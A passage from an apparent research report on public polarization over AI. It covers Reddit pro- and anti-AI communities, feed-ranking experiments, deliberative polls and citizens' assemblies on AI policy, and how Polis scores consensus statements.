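The researchers chose 21 communities because they were in conflict, so the 30.0% figure applies to places where people go to argue about AI, not to online discussion of AI in general. Moderation also weakens the comparison with general communities. Before labelling, the researchers discarded posts whose text or author was missing, usually because a moderator or the user had deleted something. These made up 31% of posts in the general communities and 8% in the 21 communities in conflict. If moderators of the general communities removed the worst posts, the labelled sample makes those communities look more civil than their users are. Deletion is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, since about 60% of the deleted posts would have had to be toxic to bring the general rate up to 30%.

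The labels cover only the titles and text of posts. They leave out comments, where most of the argument on Reddit happens, and images, which matter a great deal in communities that communicate through memes. About half the posts in the communities in conflict had no text beyond a title. The study also covers only Reddit, and people may behave differently on X or Discord.

A small number of people do most of the posting. Of the 175,246 accounts that posted in any of the 25 communities, 73% did so only once, and 962 posted more than 20 times. Of the one-time posters, 7.6% wrote something toxic, compared with 64.3% of those with 21 to 100 posts, partly because each extra post is another chance to write something toxic. Activists and abusive posters are mostly different people. Within the same community, people who discussed practical steps against AI, such as tools to protect artists' images,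 had about 30% lower odds of posting something toxic than other members.

The general public looks much less divided, since most people in both parties want more government action on AI. Some of the communities' vocabulary has spread more widely, but people can use it without joining a side. Merriam-Webster made "slop", a common name for low-quality AI content, its word of the year for 2025.

The Reddit posts meet only part of Hobolt and colleagues' test for an identity camp. They contain plenty of hostility and some evidence of identification, but they cannot show whether membership affects how people judge other matters. A survey could begin to test this by asking people whether they consider themselves pro-AI or anti-AI and what they think about unrelated subjects.

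### The argument on X, in the news and on podcasts

Studies of other media have mostly measured how people talk about AI, and few have measured how separate the two sides are. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and X posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identified three debates: whether engineers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from training at massive scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow or speed up its development. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on familiar framings. They set out to build a theory, so they did not count how many people took each side.

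People are less often neutral on some AI topics than on others. When Koçak and colleagues classified the conclusions of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 8% of those about existential risk were neutral, compared with 15% of those about jobs and 34% of those about AI and human relationships. However, the show may be more likely to invite people with firm views.

Mapping who interacts with whom online could show whether the sides are separating. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (Jess and Bayhan, 2024) maps replies, retweets and mentions in discussions of ChatGPT before and after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. It also scores the tone of each post from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Tone is a poor guide to stance, because an angry post about the letter could come from someone who wants a pause or someone who finds the idea absurd. Replies are also hard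 to interpret, since people reply to both allies and opponents.

*'Congratulations, morons'* (Axelrod, Harper and Paolillo, 2025) used retweets, which are usually endorsements, to group about 100,000 users in each of two Twitter debates, on COVID-19 vaccines and on the war in Ukraine. Opposing groups differed only slightly in how toxic their posts were. For at least two opposing groups, though, changes in toxicity were linked over time to changes in how much the groups differed in whom they retweeted. This study also selected for conflict, because it included only users who had repeatedly shared posts with words such as "fascism" or "communism". The same method could show whether supporters and opponents of AI are coming to listen to entirely different people, which cannot be determined from the Reddit figures.

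### Whether feeds make people more hostile

Many people see arguments about AI without joining any community, in a feed of posts that a platform's algorithm chooses and orders. These algorithms generally favour posts that people are likely to click, like or share, and critics suspect that this rewards hostility. But experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, including one that showed users the newest posts first, had no measurable effect on polarization.

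Three later experiments tested the idea. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned users to X's algorithm or a chronological feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down. *Science* published that experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

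| Experiment | Participants | Length of the change | Effect on feelings between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 users of X | 7 weeks in 2023 | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 users of X | 7 days in 2024 | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to 6 months in 2024–25 | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

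All three used feeling thermometers. Piccardi and colleagues had a language model check each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. Participants whose feeds pushed these posts down saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Three-quarters of all participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The effect is small and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

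X's algorithm changed opinions without changing how people felt about the parties. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people continuing to follow the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. This may help explain why the earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which also switched off the algorithm, found no effect.

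Stray and colleagues measured a gap between two ratings, so their result is not directly comparable with that of Piccardi and colleagues. The gap narrowed partly because people cooled towards their own party. Two of the five rankings individually had a significant effect. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from a politically varied set of reliable sources. Across all five, the improvement was about as large as two and a half years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media.

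Stray and colleagues think the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking. Their extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it could not change what other users and professional creators posted. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

None of these experiments measured how supporters and opponents of AI feel about each other. A ranking change might have the most effect on people who come across insults about "AI bros" or "antis" by chance. It would probably have less effect on members of r/antiai or r/DefendingAIArt, who chose to be there.

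## Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll records what a representative sample of people think about an issue before and after they study and discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to The Gazette. Organizers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, Democracy Technologies reports, and it played a part in constitutional changes in Mongolia.

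Deliberative polls randomly assign people to discussion groups, whereas members of communities such as r/antiai choose to talk with people who agree with them. Fishkin directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run most of the polls on AI, often with technology companies. The evidence on political parties comes from the United States, but the polls on AI also included people in Brazil, Germany, India, Norway and Spain.

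### How a deliberative poll works

The steps below follow the Stanford lab's online version, as described in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) and by Goyal and colleagues.

1. A polling firm recruits a sample that matches the population. An open meeting would mostly attract people with strong views or a stake in the outcome.
2. Participants answer a survey before they see any material. Nobody has to rely on their memory of what they used to think.
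3. They receive a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers check it, so that people do not argue from one side's facts or from no facts at all.
4. The organizers randomly assign participants to small groups, usually of 5 to 12 people, which keeps allies from clustering. A moderator stops talkative members from dominating. On Stanford's platform the moderator is software, which gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, prompts people who have been silent and steps in when someone is abusive.
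5. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Participants can check what they heard in the discussion, and no single authority gets the last word.
6. Participants answer the first survey's questions again, each on their own. A citizens' assembly has to agree on written recommendations, but a deliberative poll needs no agreement, so nobody has to give way for the sake of a result.
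7. A control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussion. If opinion changes because of something in the news, it should change in both groups.

The control group also shows how answers change when people are asked the same questions twice. In a 2022 poll for Meta, the owner of Facebook, the control group's answers moved closer together on 69 of 71 questions, although its members had discussed nothing. Without a control group, the organizers would have credited deliberation with this kind of convergence.

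### Whether discussion divides people

Discussion can also push people further apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that when like-minded people deliberate, their opinions become more extreme. If ten people who all oppose a local data centre discuss it, for example, most of the arguments they think of will be against it, so each person leaves with more reasons for the same view. Much of the discussion on r/antiai and r/DefendingAIArt is also among like-minded people.

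Random assignment reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If 80% of the public favours testing AI models before release, about one in nine randomly chosen groups of ten will contain only supporters of testing. Large majorities often agree on AI, so the briefing and the expert panel may have to supply the arguments that are missing from the group.

Caluwaerts and co-authors reviewed eighty papers on deliberation and polarization in 2023. Goyal and colleagues summarize the result as a roughly even split between papers that found an increase in polarization and papers that found a decrease. The count doesn't measure how large the effects were, and it combines studies of like-minded groups with studies of groups designed to be diverse. It is still a good reason to doubt promises that discussion will bring people together.

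The best-known evidence for that promise is America in One Room, which brought 523 people to Dallas in September 2019. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes how they discussed proposals that divide the parties on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, with a briefing that experts from both sides had vetted. In 2021 Fishkin and three co-authors reported that, compared with a control group, participants had moved towards the other party's supporters on many of the most divisive proposals and felt more warmly about those supporters, which reduced both issue and affective polarization.

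Stanford and its partner Helena later held another America in One Room on changes to the electoral system. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of their announcement, support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions rose by nearly 17 points to 67%. Among Republicans it rose from 35% to 58%, which narrowed the gap between them and the other participants. Dissatisfaction with American democracy fell by 18 points overall and by 31 among Republicans.

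Party leaders had been sending opposing cues on most of these subjects for years, and a few days of discussion still changed people's views. Views on AI should be easier to change in one way, because fewer people have a party position to give up, but that also leaves less partisan division for discussion to reduce.

### Opinion mixing

A fall in the variance of opinion could mean that people persuaded one another, or merely that everyone drifted towards the middle. Goyal and colleagues tried to separate the two by measuring what they call opinion mixing, meaning how far people change places relative to one another. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). It takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the two are in the same order in both surveys:

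τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

τ is 1 if nobody changes places and −1 if the whole order reverses. Suppose four people rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they favour testing AI models before release. The table shows their first answers and two possible sets of second answers.

| | Before | After: everyone drifts | After: people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 |
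| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Variance | 7.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| τ compared with before | | 1 | 0.33 |

Four people make six pairs. When everyone drifts towards the middle, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 6 ÷ 6 = 1. In the last column, Ana has overtaken Ben and Chloe has overtaken Dev, while the other four pairs kept their order, so τ is (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33. The second answers are 4, 5, 6 and 7 in both cases, so the variance is the same. Only τ reflects that Ana, the strongest opponent of testing at the start, is now keener on it than Ben.

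Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two of Meta's forums. The 2022 forum, on bullying and safety in virtual reality, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 forum, on AI chatbots, had 1,529 participants who answered both surveys. τ was lower among participants than among controls on 69 of 71 questions (97%) in 2022 and on 41 of 44 (93%) in 2023. The median τ was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for controls in 2022, and 0.33 and 0.39 in 2023.

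The effect is consistent but small. About 69% of pairs kept their order among people who had not deliberated (τ = 0.39), compared with about 66% among those who had (τ = 0.33), so deliberation changed the order of two or three more pairs in every hundred. Most of the reordering also happened without any discussion, which suggests that people hold the opinions they give to pollsters loosely.

Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views. Confusion would also produce it, because τ does not show whether people changed their answers for good reasons or out of carelessness. Part of the effect could be mechanical, since small random changes can more easily reorder people whose answers are close together. Participants' answers were closer together than the controls' in 2023. In 2022 they were further apart, but τ still fell, so this cannot be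 the whole explanation.

In 2022, the variance of participants' answers rose on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with two among the controls. In 2023 it rose on only four of 44 questions and fell on the other 40, by more than 10% on 20 of them. Deliberation thus increased disagreement on some subjects and reduced it on others, which would help to explain why the eighty papers disagree. Participants with extreme opinions moved towards the average slightly more than controls with extreme opinions did.

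To find out what changes minds, Goyal and colleagues analysed a third event, a 2021 discussion of political, climate and economic reforms at 38 American colleges. A language model coded 6,232 statements. Opinion moved most in groups whose members had spoken in favour of a proposal, and it moved further when speakers backed their statements with examples or anecdotes. Arguments that were new to the group had no detectably greater effect. The pattern held even for participants who had said nothing about the proposal. This event had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already persuaded them, so the pattern does not prove that the speakers caused the change.

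The researchers left identity questions out of their analysis, so their results cannot show whether the partisan gap narrowed. Individual participants could have changed their positions whether or not it did.

### What deliberation did to views of AI

Arnesen, Broderstad, Fishkin and co-authors ran a deliberative poll in Norway on three uses of AI by public authorities: deciding where to settle refugees, assigning people to a welfare-to-work programme, and making parole decisions. After learning about these cases and deliberating, participants were more supportive overall of using AI in the decisions, according to the abstract published by Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses Fishkin's lab. The poll had a control group, so the event probably caused the change.

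In the 2023 Meta forum, 1,545 participants from a broader public discussed what principles should guide how chatbots deal with users. The table shows the share who thought AI had a positive impact. It also shows the change in support for two proposals, in points on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the change in the control group.

| Country | Positive impact, before | Positive impact, after | Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | They may do so if the user knows and can delete them |
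|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | −1.15 | +0.57 |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | −0.46 (not significant) | +0.33 (not significant) |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | −0.49 | +0.99 |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | −0.60 | +0.51 |

Participants in all four countries became more positive about AI in general. On the specific proposals, they became more favourable to a feature when it gave users control and less favourable when it did not. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

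Using chatbots, as well as hearing arguments, may have made participants' views more positive. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool rose by 7 to 12 points in each country during the project, and Chang and colleagues note that many had tried a chatbot after receiving their invitation. The figures on positive impact are also raw changes, not adjusted for any change among the controls.

The American results are the weakest. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each country and found a statistically significant difference on four in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and 11 in Spain. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 36 comparisons, so the American participants may have changed their minds on very little.

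At the forum, people who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious about AI than people who had, and the gap usually narrowed as each group moved towards the other. This narrowing matters because, when the Annenberg survey from the summer of 2026 asked whether AI would be bad for the country, the gap between heavy users and non-users was five times as large as the partisan gap. The forum's report breaks down its results by gender, age, education and chatbot use, but not by party.

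Later forums covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In October 2024, participants in a third Meta forum discussed how agents should offer "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact, according to the Stanford lab's April 2025 report. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes two national forums for Meta on wearable AI devices, with 300 participants in the United States and 250 in India.

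The first Industry-Wide Forum, in November 2025, brought in more companies. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part, and 503 people from the United States and India deliberated on AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses if the agent had to protect their privacy or ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives before-and-after figures, so they cannot show whether deliberation made people more cautious. The lab planned a larger forum for 2026.

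Only one of the Stanford polls on AI dealt directly with a disputed law. Colorado passed an act in 2024 that requires developers to protect consumers from foreseeable risks and from discrimination by algorithms, and then postponed enforcement to June 30, 2026, according to GovTech. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado to discuss the act's proposals on work, health care, housing and legal responsibility, with control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes this design but not which way opinion moved. The samples are small for measuring party differences. A percentage from 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, and Colorado's Republicans and Democrats would each be only a fraction of the 52.

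Where results show a direction, people mostly moved towards accepting AI on conditions. None of these polls was about catastrophic risk, licences for developers or a pause in AI development. Someone who becomes more comfortable with a chatbot that remembers conversations has not necessarily become less worried about humans losing control of advanced AI.

### Briefing people without discussion

The questions closest to safety measures come from surveys in which people read arguments but don't meet. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation calls these public consultation surveys. Its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults, who took about 20 minutes each. Respondents read a short introduction to AI, its benefits and its risks, then a proposal that AI programs making important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, should have to pass a government-approved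 test before use. They rated how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against, presented alternately, and then said whether they favoured it.

Most respondents found both sides convincing. Among Republicans, 65% were persuaded by the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation, but 84% still favoured the test. The table compares that survey, reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with a February 2026 survey of 2,509 adults, reported in its *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

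| Proposal | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use | 84% | 81% | 78% | 82% |
| Government audits of AI already in use | 82% | 78% | 73% | 77% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 75% | 77% | 81% | 82% |

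No partisan gap in the table exceeds five points. In 2026 the program also found that majorities of both parties supported a federal agency to oversee AI (85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans) and an international treaty on large-scale AI (82% and 78%).

Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026 found a gap of 24 points on whether the government had done too little about AI. The briefing in the Maryland survey is only one possible reason for the difference between the two results. Annenberg let people say that the amount of regulation was about right, while the Maryland survey asked them to favour or oppose a specific rule. The Maryland survey also did not ask for opinions on testing before people read the arguments, so the effect of the arguments is unknown. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards without any briefing, which suggests that a concrete and reasonable-sounding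 rule attracts most of the support by itself.

Republican support fell between the two surveys on the two proposals that would have the government supervise companies, by six points on testing and nine on audits. Democratic support hardly moved, and Republican support for the other three proposals rose. President Trump issued his order against state AI laws between the surveys, in December 2025. Republicans following their party's lead would produce this pattern. But the margin of error on such a comparison is roughly 5 or 6 points, the respondents came from online panels that people join voluntarily, and the two surveys may have briefed them differently. The drop on audits is probably real, but its cause is unknown.

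Independents were less enthusiastic than supporters of either party, with 63% favouring the test in 2025. They were also more likely to say they had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI (46%, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats).

In the summer of 2026 the Program for Public Consultation repeated its AI questions in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, with 19,564 respondents. Majorities of both parties supported every proposal in every state and district. Republican support for the federal agency ranged from 66% to 85%. These results are useful to politicians who suspect that national percentages hide opposition at home. They cannot show how much Americans agree about AI policy in general, because, as the program's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) acknowledges, it chose questions that had already won bipartisan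 support in earlier surveys of briefed respondents.

### Who takes part

Few of the people organizers approach end up deliberating. For the 2023 Meta forum, YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of them and 1,545 took part, or 9.4% of those interviewed. The Maryland survey had a response rate of 7.9%, although answering questions online for 20 minutes is much less demanding than a weekend of discussion.

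Chang and colleagues weighted their results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and concluded that the results apply to each country's whole population. Those weights cannot correct for differences in curiosity about AI. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. That share was probably well above the public's. People with little interest in AI, or a strong dislike of it, may have been the most likely to decline to take part.

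The control group does not fully solve this problem. The organizers drew both groups at random from people who had expressed interest, so the groups were comparable at first. But 39% of those invited to deliberate attended, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey. If the people who gave up a weekend were also the most willing to change their minds, some of the difference between the groups comes from who attended rather than from the deliberation.

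### Who writes the briefing and who pays

A briefing can be accurate and still favour one side. In the Maryland survey, supporters of testing cited real cases, such as a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Opponents mostly gave general warnings about bureaucracy and lost innovation. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text and judged that it gave the strongest arguments being made. Perhaps there were no equally vivid examples of useful AI products that regulation had kept off the market, since such products are hard to point to. Either way, readers would find the supporters' case easier to remember. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving random halves of a sample different briefings, each approved by the same reviewers, and comparing the results.

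Technology companies have paid for or joined most of the Stanford polls on AI, so an obvious worry is that the companies get the answers they want. Meta does publish the results. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) explains that the company believes openness leads to better and safer products and wants other companies, researchers and governments to benefit from what participants said. Not all the results favor the company. Meta keeps large amounts of data about its users, and participants in three countries turned significantly against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling users. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the organizers had civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vet the briefing.

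Sponsors have more influence over the questions. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and the subject was how chatbots should behave, which takes for granted that companies will offer them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the forum's subject as questions the industry was already considering while developing agents. Participants could ask for an approval button but had no proposal to consider for delaying agents until someone had tested them. A paper by Malkin and Alnemr, summarized by The Living Library, compares who commissioned such projects, what their remit was and what came of them. A poll on safety measures would be more convincing if a legislature or a foundation with no product to sell had set the agenda.

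### Whether the effects last

Researchers have followed up America in One Room more thoroughly than any poll on AI. About a year after the Dallas weekend, Fishkin and co-authors found that participants still differed from the control group in both their voting intentions and their actual votes, and attributed the difference to greater political engagement. This is evidence that deliberation can have lasting effects, but people can stay engaged while drifting back to the party line on particular policies.

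In the Meta forums, participants answered the second survey after the final expert session, when the arguments were fresh. Any changes in their views may have faded later. In a 2024 experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effects of reading a politician's statement about AI had disappeared after about two months. A weekend of discussion is a much stronger treatment than one statement, but these two findings don't show how much longer its effects on views of AI would last.

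Participants also return to living among people who have not deliberated. If their party's leaders later take a clear position on AI audits, participants will hear that position many times from people they trust, having heard the expert panel only once. A deliberative poll can show that supporters of both parties are capable of agreeing on a rule after a fair hearing, but not whether they would still agree after an election campaign about it.

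In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "Deliberation Day" on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. The cost of moderators is one obstacle, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* tests whether software could moderate well enough to make discussion on that scale realistic.

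## Citizens' assemblies and open consultations on AI

The members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery and have to agree on a text, whereas participants in a deliberative poll finish by answering survey questions individually. In an open consultation, anyone can propose statements and vote on other people's. Organizers have tried both assemblies and open consultations on AI, in Belgium, Switzerland, England, the United States and Taiwan.

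Supporters say that assemblies reduce division as well as produce advice. *New Paper*, by DemNext, an organization that promotes assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar panels worldwide and cites growing evidence that they reduce polarization. But even if an assembly's members come to agree, the rest of the public may stay as divided as before.

### How members agree on a text

Members usually meet for several days spread over weeks. They question experts, draft in small groups and bring the drafts to the full assembly for debate and a vote. Many organizers require a supermajority, such as 80%, before a recommendation goes into the final report. In an assembly of 60, an 80% threshold lets 13 members block a proposal, so drafters have a reason to win opponents over instead of outvoting them. But they may do this with vague wording that barely addresses the question that divided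 the members.

The best-documented assemblies on AI do not report a supermajority rule. At Belgium's 2024 panel, facilitators asked members whether they agreed to include each of nine messages in the report, and all nine passed almost unanimously. The vote is weaker evidence of shared opinion than it looks, because a member can agree to include a message without believing all of it. One member, by contrast, agreed with the message about human control of AI but abstained because he felt he had taken too little part in the debate.

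### Assemblies on AI since 2023

In October 2023, the Center for New Democratic Processes and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University convened the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI. Its members discussed risk assessment and who should be held responsible for harm, according to Brookings. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* reports that the 40 members came from 21 states.

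A few weeks later, while the British government hosted its AI Safety Summit, a People's Panel on AI met for a week. Its members, drawn from across England, talked to experts and attended events held alongside the summit. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reported that their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that included citizens.

Belgium's foreign ministry held its panel while the country chaired the Council of the European Union. According to the Belgian Presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organizers sent half of their letters to people in less favourable economic circumstances, who volunteer less often, and deliberately recruited many young people. They paid each member 320 euros, and only three of the 60 dropped out.

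Members wanted global agreements on AI, including basic rules for its use in war. They thought willing countries should start without waiting for the rest, as some did with landmines. In high-risk decisions such as medical diagnoses and loans, they wanted people involved throughout, not just approving the result at the end. They also suggested that Europe should be able to make companies withdraw an AI system that breaks its rules. But they worried that global agreements might slow European AI and give other powers an advantage. American support for caution also weakens when pollsters mention the risk of falling behind.

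The most recent of these assemblies met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the assembly's 20 proposals, which include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a task force against cybercrime. In their preamble, members called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

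| | United States, 2023 | Belgium, 2024 | Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Selection | Random, from the adult population | 16,200 letters, 1,170 volunteers, then a lottery | 7,000 letters, 177 volunteers, then a lottery |
| Meetings | Eight days by video | Three weekends in person | Two weekends in person |
| Organizer | University researcher and a civic organization | Foreign ministry | Two universities |

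The Swiss proposals contained little about loss of control over advanced AI. The organizers surveyed 734 residents beforehand, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet the assembly members' five priority issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI-made content, and responsible use. A professor at the centre that organized the assembly introduced the members to AI, and a different speaker might have led them to other priorities. But they also heard from two national parliamentarians and a speaker from another organization, and they rated the centre's neutrality 9.8 out of 11.

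A lottery among volunteers can also underrepresent one political side. In the Swiss survey, 11.2% of those who gave a political position placed themselves on the right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10), compared with 6.8% of the volunteers. The organizers then used political position as a selection criterion, which raised the share to 8.1%. The Belgian organizers balanced their panel by language, region, age, sex, origin and economic situation, but not by politics, so the panel's near-unanimous votes cannot show that left and right agreed.

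### What governments did with the results

The Belgian panel came too late to influence the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, because negotiators had already settled the text. Members heard a presentation about the Act on their first weekend. Belgian and European officials responded to the panel's nine messages at a closing event in May 2024. In a text published by Press Club Brussels Europe, the presidency acknowledged some distance between the Act and citizens' concerns, especially about deepfakes and the environment. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* explains that members wrote a vision of what is desirable instead of a list of recommendations, which makes it hard to judge whether governments followed their advice.

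Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, are much harsher. They observed the panel and argue that its design steered members towards existing EU policy, which large technology companies had lobbied to shape. In their view, the panel then made that policy appear to have public approval, which they call "citizenwashing". The members' report partly supports them, since it asks for more investment in European AI and looser rules on public funding for it. But it also calls monopolies in AI unsustainable and suggests a robot tax, ideas that are unlikely to have come from technology companies.

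No government had promised to respond to the Swiss, American or English assemblies. The Swiss organizers said they would look for ways to bring the proposals into later political debates. Their final report, published three months after the last session, mentions no official response.

Democracy Without Borders reports that a coalition launched at the 2025 AI summit in Paris planned a deliberative poll of 10,000 people from more than 100 countries. Campaigners were still asking for a citizens' track when the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

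### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is free software for open consultations. According to The Computational Democracy Project, organizers have used it with groups of 40 to 40,000 people. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain how it works in *Polis*.

1. Organizers ask a question and can add some opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also add short statements of their own for others to vote on.
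3. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. Where someone has not voted on a statement, the software fills in the average vote on it. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
4. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike appear close together, and divides them into two to five opinion groups.
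5. It scores each statement by its support in every group. Organizers can sort by this score, called group-informed consensus, to find common ground.

The score starts with an estimate, for each group, of the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

P = (1 + number who agree) ÷ (2 + number who voted)

group-informed consensus = P for group 1 × P for group 2 × … and so on for every group

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator sets the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keeps a few early votes from producing extreme estimates.

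| Statement | Large group | Small group | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should report serious AI incidents | 74 agree, P = 75 ÷ 100 = 0.75 | 14 agree, P = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 | 76% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 |
| Governments should pause advanced AI | 97 agree, P = 98 ÷ 100 = 0.98 | 3 agree, P = 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20 | 86% | 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.20 |

The pause has more supporters, but incident reporting scores almost three times as high because both groups support it. A small group united against a statement can keep it far down the list, however popular it is elsewhere.

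The formula can also favour a statement that most of the larger group does not support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people, in which 60 of the 100 approve a statement. If 60% of each group approve it, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, leaving out the added 1 and 2. If all 30 members of the small group but only 30 of the 70 in the large group approve it, the score rises to 1 × 0.43 = 0.43.

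Blair and colleagues mainly object that Polis relies on one division of the participants, which may miss other important disagreements. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, accepts that scores can change considerably with the way the software draws the groups. To score a statement, Blair and colleagues propose splitting participants by whether they approve of each of the other statements, scoring the statement across each split, and averaging the results.

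A statement can also rank first with little support. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who agree only within their own party, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a couple of opinions. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its support in the least favourable group, so the opinions those two people share would count as common ground. Readers of any such ranking also need to see the percentages of support.

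### The vTaiwan consultation on AI

Taiwan has used Polis to make policy for longer than most places. In 2014, volunteers launched vTaiwan, which links online voting to meetings with officials and experts. It has since involved more than 200,000 people and contributed to 26 pieces of legislation, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025).

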